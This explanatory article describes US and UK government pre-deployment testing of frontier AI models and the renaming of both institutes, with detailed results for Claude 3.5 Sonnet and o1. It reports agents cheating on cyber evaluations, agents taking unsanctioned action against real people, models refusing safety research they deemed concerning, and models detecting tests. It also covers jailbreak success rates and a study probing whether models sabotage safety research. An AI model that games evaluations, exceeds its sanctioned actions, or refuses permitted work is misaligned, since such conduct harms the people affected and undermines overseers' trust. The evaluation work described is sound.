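# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, after the US and UK AI safety institutes were renamed

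## How a government tests an AI model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the larger versions of Anthropic's Claude. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through long tasks with little supervision, so even its developer cannot easily predict everything users will get it to do. Since 2024, leading AI companies have let two government bodies, one American and one British, examine some of these models before release, in what are usually called pre-deployment tests.

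A government that does no testing has to take the developer's word for what a model can do, or wait until the model is released to find out. Britain's AISI says test results give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Government testing also brings in expertise from outside the company. Companies know their own models, but many of the people who know most about chemical weapons or state hacking work for governments. Microsoft entered partnerships with the US and UK in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents them as a way to combine government expertise with the company's own experience and to build public trust.

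Neither country's law requires any of this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with the car industry, where the federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration is openly wary of regulation, and one of the American testing body's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

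Britain set up its institute to inform ministers rather than to license products. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and urged companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Companies had no legal duty to comply. The government was then considering changes to a pending cyber security bill, but these concerned protecting essential services and reporting incidents and near misses.

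### The two institutes

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is also its acting head, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. According to its website, the institute, now known as CAISSI, will sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, but none of its listed tasks lets it block a release.

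The UK institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July, along with the breakup of the institute's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In October the finance ministry, HM Treasury, promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The funding has come without legal powers, and the company still decides whether to release its model. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute is not a regulator and described its results as early warnings of potential harm rather than stamps of "safe" or "unsafe".

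Both bodies have changed names since their founding, the American one twice.

| Institute | Name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US | U.S. AI Safety Institute | From its founding, after a 2023 executive order, to June 2025 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 |
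| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to 14 February 2025 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Since 14 February 2025 |

"Super intelligence" in the newest name is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST's general web page on AI had the term as its title by 30 September 2026, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the institute's new name on 12 October.

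### From the developer's offer to the system card

Developers have no legal duty to submit models for testing, so they decide which ones to hand over and when. Testers usually receive a near-final version, because the company may still be adjusting the model while they work. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A snapshot can differ from the released model, but in this case the difference seems to have been slight. The two had given very similar results on related measures, so the testers used the released model for one comparison when the snapshot was unavailable. Some tested models are released much later or not at all. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including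 some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

The two sides then settle the terms of access. With the most basic access, testers send requests and read answers through an interface, much as a paying customer would. Deeper access can mean a version without its safeguards, a view of the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), or technical details of the filters around it. These terms vary between companies even within a single study. Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models they tested but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. For work on safeguards, the same institute had more access from both companies, including "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The terms also cover how many days the testers have and where they work. The American agreements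 allow for testing in classified settings. Testers often have little time, and outside evaluators generally have limited access and technical information as well. A hurried test is more likely to miss what a model can do than to exaggerate it.

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests. Testers ask the model hundreds of questions, and a program scores the answers. The AI data company Scale published one such set, DualChem, in October 2026 through a partnership with the US institute. It should help government agencies judge the chemistry risks that models pose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Question sets are easy to repeat on each new model, but they mostly measure knowledge, and a model that can describe an attack may still fail to carry one out.

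In agent tasks, testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work through many steps. The score depends heavily on how long they let it run. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing power changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, so a test with a low cap can understate what a model can do. Cheating can overstate it, and the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations that July. More seriously, the institute disclosed later in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

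Experts also probe the model by hand, following up odd answers and looking for weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Much dangerous information is already in textbooks and online, so a government wants to know how much more a would-be attacker could do with the model, and an uplift study comes close to measuring that. The method is still unsettled, and in late 2026 the US institute was seeking public comment on a draft guide to it, with a deadline of 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

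A score means little by itself, so testers run the same tasks on earlier models and compare the results. In mid-2026 the UK institute used such comparisons to report that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These comparisons require results for the earlier models, so the record is incomplete if a company drops out of testing for a year.

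Government testers report their findings to the developer. In one case, NIST researchers found two new flaws in an OpenAI agent that operates a computer for its user. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique. The combination could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. Companies don't have to act on such findings, and NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements". Evaluators from other American agencies may join the institute's staff in a test, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists.

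The last step is publishing the results, which is optional. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and known risks, which may summarise what outside testers found. The institute may also publish its own account. The UK institute says that its results often contain sensitive material, and it keeps its methods confidential partly so that nobody can prepare a model to pass. The US institute had stopped publishing its evaluations by August 2026, when members of Congress began to ask why. When no report appears, outsiders can seldom tell whether the model went untested or the results were kept private.

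### Capability, safeguards and alignment

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. To test hacking, for example, the testers build a simulated computer network called a cyber range, place the model at its edge and see how far in it can get. In early 2026, the UK institute tested seven models on two such ranges to measure how well they could sustain a long sequence of attacks. These tests do not measure a model's intentions, because a model that breaks into the simulated network on request is doing what its user asked.

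Safeguard evaluations test the protections against misuse: the model's training to refuse harmful requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of accounts. Testers look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request that gets around the protections, and record how much work it took. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models and found a jailbreak for every one, but that breaking in took 40 times longer than it once had. No safeguard held against specialists with time to spare, but one that takes many hours to break will stop many people who are less skilled or less patient.

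Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when nobody is trying to misuse it. Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and asked them to help with safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, to see whether they would sabotage the work by deliberately doing it badly. A separate AI model played the user and invented the results that the assistant's tools returned. The testers varied the research's aim and method, whether the assistant was working on itself or another model, and whether it worked alone. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage, but human reviewers checked a subset and found only false alarms. Two of the models, the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with research they described as inappropriate or concerning.

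A model may notice that it is being tested, which makes such a test less reliable. The Opus 4.5 snapshot raised the possibility of being tested in 12.7% of cases when it answered without a reasoning stage and 17.1% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures include only suspicions that the models wrote down. When the testers asked directly, both models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. Their finding of no confirmed sabotage is somewhat reassuring, but much less so than a confirmed case would have been alarming.

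### Testing with and without safeguards

American testers frequently receive models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testing these versions shows roughly the most an attacker could get from the model if every safeguard failed, whether through a jailbreak or because someone stole the model itself. Testers can find out what a customer could get from the model on the day of release by testing the finished product.

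Testing a model with its safeguards and testing it without them can give very different results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement in the product, but it doesn't measure the underlying model's hacking ability, which may have risen at the same time. Testers who had only the product could easily mistake refusal for inability, while testers who had only the version without safeguards could not tell how exposed the public would be at launch. The product's safeguards also vary, since OpenAI sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, and a company can tighten or loosen its safeguards after release.

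### Four measures of the testing

A voluntary programme can shrink without anybody ending it. The number of tests may hold steady, or grow, while the tests themselves become shallower or their results disappear from view. Four measures pick up changes that a simple count would miss:

- which companies take part, and whether they submit their strongest models or only some of them;
- what risks the institutes test for, in particular whether they look at alignment as well as at cyberattack and weapons;
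- how much access the testers get, including versions without safeguards, the model's reasoning, and enough time before release to use them;
- what the institutes and the developers publish, and whether it is detailed enough for outsiders to compare one model with the next.

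## 2023 to 2024: the first agreements and joint tests

Britain asked for early access to AI models before it had an institute to test them. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. According to the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), the state was also putting £100 million into an expert taskforce, which became the UK institute that November. The commitment was worded loosely enough that a company could meet it by giving researchers "priority access" to a model that had been on sale for months.

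### Promises at Bletchley Park

The promise grew at the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight AI firms had agreed to pre-deployment testing.

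The summit's written statement on testing is more cautious, and does not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, from Amazon Web Services to xAI, that along with governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted responsibility for safety testing, while governments claimed an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also test models, both before and after deployment.

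The statement also tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so on a strict reading Britain had a clear claim to test little beyond the models of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Countries where a model was only in use remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, and governments planned to share test results with them when it was safe to do so.

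Some participants noticed that the arrangement would do little to bind anyone. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* includes warm statements from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but neither mentioned handing over a model. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the same release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

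By early 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies urging Britain to speed up its tests, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. They wanted to know what would happen if the institute found a flaw and how long the tests would take, since a company can't easily schedule a launch around a test of unknown length.

In May 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have fallen through. Citing reporting by Politico, it said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the UK institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. This account was controversial at the time. It is hard to say whether any company broke a promise, because Sunak implied in his speech that there was a promise to submit models, but the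 written statement contains none, and nobody published the details of any private understanding.

The UK institute's first published results covered only models that the public could already use. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from the same month, announced these tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. The institute might also have tested unreleased models and kept the results private.

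Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model on 20 June 2024. The institute shared its results with the US institute under a partnership that the two governments had signed in April. Anthropic announced the test without giving any scores. The UK institute also developed a jailbreak against this version of the model, and both institutes used that jailbreak again in the autumn.

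### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each provides for the institute to have access to "major new models" "prior to and following their public release". The institute and each company would also research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

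This deal covered two companies instead of Bletchley's ten, but it was firmer because both had signed a document that dealt specifically with access.

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders don't know what counts as a "major" model, how long before release the institute gets it, whether it comes with its safeguards on, or whether a company can stop the institute from publishing a result. If the company alone decides which models are major, it can withhold a model without breaking the agreement.

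A memorandum of understanding normally records what the parties intend to do without legally obliging them to do it. It gives staff on both sides standing permission to work together and lets them settle matters like confidentiality before a launch is near. But it gives the institute no power to demand a model, delay a release or penalise a company that stops cooperating. It also depends on the government in office. NIST presented the testing as building on President Biden's executive order on AI, which a later president could revoke, and the institute renegotiated both agreements in 2026, the year of the wider expansion that Axios covered in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

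### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Four weeks later, the US and UK AI safety institutes published a technical report on their tests of it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes had run separate tests while comparing notes on methods, and had given Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

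For many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. At each step, their software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far, then carried out the model's proposed action on an isolated virtual computer. Staff first tried this on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed whatever was needlessly holding the model back before running the full tests.

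The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models already on the market: the June version of Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had tuned their software to suit the two Sonnet models. The tuning made them less likely to miss a dangerous new ability in the upgraded Sonnet, but it also made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

Only the US institute published biology results. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set on practical laboratory research, and compared the model's answers with those of human experts. For questions about DNA sequences and cloning, where the experts had been able to use outside tools, the testers gave the model a programming environment with standard biology software. With these tools, the model did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables and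 did significantly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. The questions concerned ordinary research rather than weapons. The testers thought an uplift study in a real laboratory would be better evidence of the model's effects.

**Hacking.** The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the player has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to get a hidden string of characters, called the "flag". The model had ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag within 100 messages.

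The upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5%, meaning that it solved 13 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts. It solved eight of them every time and the other five only sometimes, with the hardest solved in two attempts out of ten. Overall, it succeeded in 106 of its 400 attempts, or 26.5%. The 32.5% figure is arguably more relevant, because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

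The best comparison model scored 35%, solving one more challenge than Sonnet, a gap the testers considered smaller than their measurement error. The competition records give a better idea of Sonnet's ability. Sonnet always solved eight of the challenges, and the fastest human team in the original contests had needed no more than 20 minutes for any of them. Sonnet never solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 75 minutes.

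The UK institute had its own set of 47 tasks, 32 of which it had developed privately so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Experts rated the easiest tasks "technical non-expert", suitable for someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and the next grade "cybersecurity apprentice", suitable for someone with one to three years in the field. Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 82% for the June version. It solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%) and the June version solved four (29%), so here too the difference at the higher grade was a single task. GPT-4o solved 52% of the non-expert tasks and none of the apprentice tasks.

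British testers also re-examined some of the failed tasks by hand to see how much help the model would have needed. In one apprentice-level task, it sometimes named the right weakness but had no workable plan for using it. Even when the testers gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program, it couldn't produce a working attack. In another, it found every device on a network and, once it understood the task, drew up a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out even with guidance. A score of zero alone would not have shown that a user who knew what to do would have got some help from Sonnet with the planning, but would have had to do the difficult part alone.

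To test software and AI development, the US institute set nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection. In each, the model had to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% matched the starting version and 100% matched the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%. The best comparison model averaged 48% according to the technical report's summary, or 46% according to its detailed table. In either case, the testers found no statistically significant improvement over the June version.

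The UK institute's tasks would take an expert anywhere from five minutes to many hours. Sonnet's success rate was 66% in software engineering, two percentage points above its predecessor's, and 47% in general reasoning, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It nearly always failed at the long machine-learning tasks. In one, removing duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, it tried more approaches than the other models did but never tested its programs on a small sample first.

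The safeguard tests gave the most worrying results. The US institute sent the model harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and other illegal activities. Another model graded the answers from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, most of them already public, at least half scored 4 or 5. The grades are rough, because the testers had calibrated the grader on just 50 answers that staff had marked without a written standard, but grading error can't plausibly explain a change this large.

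The UK institute reused the jailbreak it had built for the June version, unchanged. On the first attempt, the upgraded model complied with 77.8% of the requests in a public set, compared with 98.7% for the June version. Within five attempts it complied with 97.8%, so the improvement would not delay an attacker for long. A jailbreak sometimes makes a model's answers worse, and therefore less useful to the attacker. The testers checked for this with a set of difficult science questions, and Sonnet's score hardly changed, falling from 60.6% to 60.1%.

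Sonnet was just as easy to misuse when it acted as an agent. A simple template raised its compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. One other public attack worked less well than it had on the June version. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and said the same was true of other public models. Neither institute tested protections outside the model, such as account monitoring.

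According to the technical report, the US institute graded answers with a version of the upgraded Sonnet that was unavailable to the public and did not refuse harmful requests. It needed this version because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst answers. Anthropic was evidently willing to give the government more access than a customer gets, at least for this purpose.

The institutes said they had tested the model during "a limited period of access" and expected ordinary users to find better ways of using it, and more thorough ways around its safeguards, than they had. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so spending more might have raised the scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the findings as preliminary for the same reasons. The technical report warns against taking the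 results as a sign that the model was, or was not, safe to release.

### OpenAI's o1

The second joint test examined OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The results came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. This time, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not on safeguards. They may have left out safeguards because the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

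It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then reran everything. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. The comparison models were the same three as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), compared with 14 for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the others had solved and three more, all in cryptography, including one that it solved on all ten attempts. It also kept solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress. Halving the allowance had made almost no difference for Sonnet. The limit may therefore have held o1 back more than the others, and o1's true ability may have been somewhat higher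 than its score.

On the British challenges, o1 did worse than Sonnet, solving 79% of the non-expert tasks against Sonnet's 90%. Its score on the apprentice tasks is uncertain. The technical report's summary gives 46%, the same as Sonnet's, but the report's results section and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%. The results section lists 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. Somebody may have copied the figure from a narrower group of tasks, since o1 also scored 36% on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery. The non-expert figure is therefore more reliable for comparing other British hacking results with o1's.

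In biology the US institute again used LAB-Bench. o1 was about as good as human experts at reading tables and seemed weaker in the other four categories. When it had tools and its most common answer out of 20 was taken as final, it matched the experts on cloning. In a new test, the institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list, and scores generally fell. Strict marking explains some of the fall, since many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. But the fall also suggests that the multiple-choice format had slightly inflated the models' scores.

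In AI development, o1 averaged 48% on MLAgentBench, compared with 49% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, it scored 50% and Sonnet scored 67%. The biggest shortfall was in a group of tasks with faulty tools, where o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. The early version's trouble with tools probably explains this gap better than such a large drop in ability would, and it shows how a test before release can understate what the finished product can do.

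NIST judged that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography. It repeated that the testers had limited time and resources.

The results are public only because the two institutes chose to publish them. The developers' own documents contain only a few lines about the tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions that the joint testing took place, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the government evaluations are "not included in this report".

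### How far later scores can be compared with these

The two technical reports are the obvious baseline for judging what the institutes did later, because they include scores, comparison models and long descriptions of method. The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the first test and a comparison model in the second, so the reports also show how much the same model's score can vary between tests.

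| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November report | Upgraded Sonnet, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| UK hacking tasks, non-expert, same measure | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice, same measure | 36% | 46% | 36% or 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| UK software engineering, average success | 66% | 67% | 50% |

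Within a month, Sonnet's score rose ten points on the apprentice tasks and fell eight on MLAgentBench. The apprentice result went from five of 14 tasks to six of 13, so one more success and one fewer task produced the gain. On MLAgentBench, the testers had changed the rules from five attempts per task with up to 60 messages each in November to ten attempts with up to 100 messages or two hours of computing in December. The December average also covers eight tasks, although the text mentions nine. The missing task doesn't explain the drop, because Sonnet's November average would have been slightly higher without it, so the remaining explanations are the new rules and chance.

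So a difference of a few points between one of these scores and a later one means very little. The scores may also use different measures. Sonnet's 46% counts a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. An average success rate is much harder to raise, so the small gap between 46% and 50% understates the progress.

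The two reports are more dependable as a record of what the institutes examined. Neither contains an alignment evaluation. The closest is a British task, new in December, in which the agent had to make sure a program would keep working after the agent itself was shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Sonnet in 21%. This was still a capability test because the agent was following instructions.

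### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results came out, the US institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The institute chaired it, and the other members came from the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to pool their expertise and develop new tests together in fields such as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

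The o1 test involved several of the same agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, reviewed records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. NIST also credits experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security with helping on biology. Intelligence and security officials were therefore already helping to judge what the models could do before the US institute dropped "safety" from its name.

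## February to July 2025: both institutes are renamed

At the start of 2025, the US institute's work was based on two documents that President Biden had signed. His October 2023 executive order on AI had led to the institute's creation. A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and listed the risks it should test for. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

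Biden's order had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so the revocation did not affect them.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". It also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The institute was clearly subject to this review, and for the next four months nobody outside the government knew what would happen to it.

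The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Dastin reported for Reuters that she had overseen the agreements with the two companies. The head of NIST had left at the start of the year, so both the institute and its parent agency lacked a permanent leader.

The AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cancelled plans for the US institute's staff to attend. Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

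On 19 February, news broke that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on people still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were on probation, so the plan could have emptied it, Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, an article in the business magazine Fortune.

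Well before the US institute was renamed, some of its defenders and the new commerce secretary were describing it in terms of security, competition and standards. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called its staff the country's "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch model" built on standards, like the one in cybersecurity. The institute narrowly escaped the major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

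### Britain, 14 February

Britain renamed its institute first. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit closed. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, links the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

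The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier models. This work may have been less new than it appeared in the press release. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the institute's scientists were already collaborating closely with Dstl on the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that serves both peaceful research and weapons.

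The press release also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change". His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the same point.

The institute's founding remit contradicts them. When Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the institute's four original areas as misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that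 the institute had also invited grant applications on societal questions.

The published tests give Kyle more support. Neither the institute's first published results nor its joint reports with the Americans included a test for bias. In frontier model testing, Kyle mostly gave up work that the institute had promised but was not visibly doing.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answers this concern. In it, he assigned bias, one of the abandoned subjects, to other parts of the technology department. Their work on it consists of a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking the AI systems that organisations are adopting. As Kyle described them, neither involves testing a frontier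 model before release.

The press release does not mention loss of human control. Meyer inferred from this, prematurely, that the institute no longer seemed to be watching for "AI running amok". In his letter of 24 February, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". He wrote that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them", and his statement to Parliament that day called the institute "critical to this mission".

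Kyle put this at the end of his letter, under the risks of tomorrow, and gave it no new team or money. But its inclusion kept the subject in the institute's remit, and AISI went on to treat it as a main line of work, later listing alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. The list also includes "human influence" and "societal resilience", so much of the old societal agenda continued after the announcement too.

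Kyle widened the institute's remit in a way that attracted little notice. Under the Bletchley statement, Britain's role had covered little beyond British-made models. Kyle told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", but that Britain had to examine models from everywhere, and he wanted the institute at the forefront of testing them, whether open or closed. The institute can act on this for open models, because anyone can download and test them, but it still needs the developer's consent to test a closed foreign model before release.

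### The Anthropic memorandum

Alongside the new name, the government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 13 February and carrying the names of Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most of it is about using AI in public services, science and the wider economy. One clause continues the company's research with the institute on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems". Anthropic also promised to keep working closely with the institute under its new name.

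The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it contains no promise of access to models before release. It shows that Anthropic, a leading developer, was willing to keep working with the renamed institute. It also put the British government in an awkward position, because the department that housed the institute was now exploring how to use the products of a company whose models the institute tested. The memorandum leaves future purchasing decisions open. A department that hopes to use a product has some reason to prefer good news about it, though nothing in the memorandum suggests that the institute would go easier on Anthropic.

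### The United States, 3 June

On 29 May, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the administration would rename the US institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, the administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

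In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick presented the US institute's renaming as a break with the past. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, commented the next day that the language was somewhat contradictory, though he read it as confirming the administration's commitment to AI standards (Carvão, 2025). The first promise is also odd because the institute had run only voluntary tests, which had not limited anyone.

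Below the rhetoric comes a list of six duties, which is much closer to the 2024 memorandum than Lutnick's tone would suggest.

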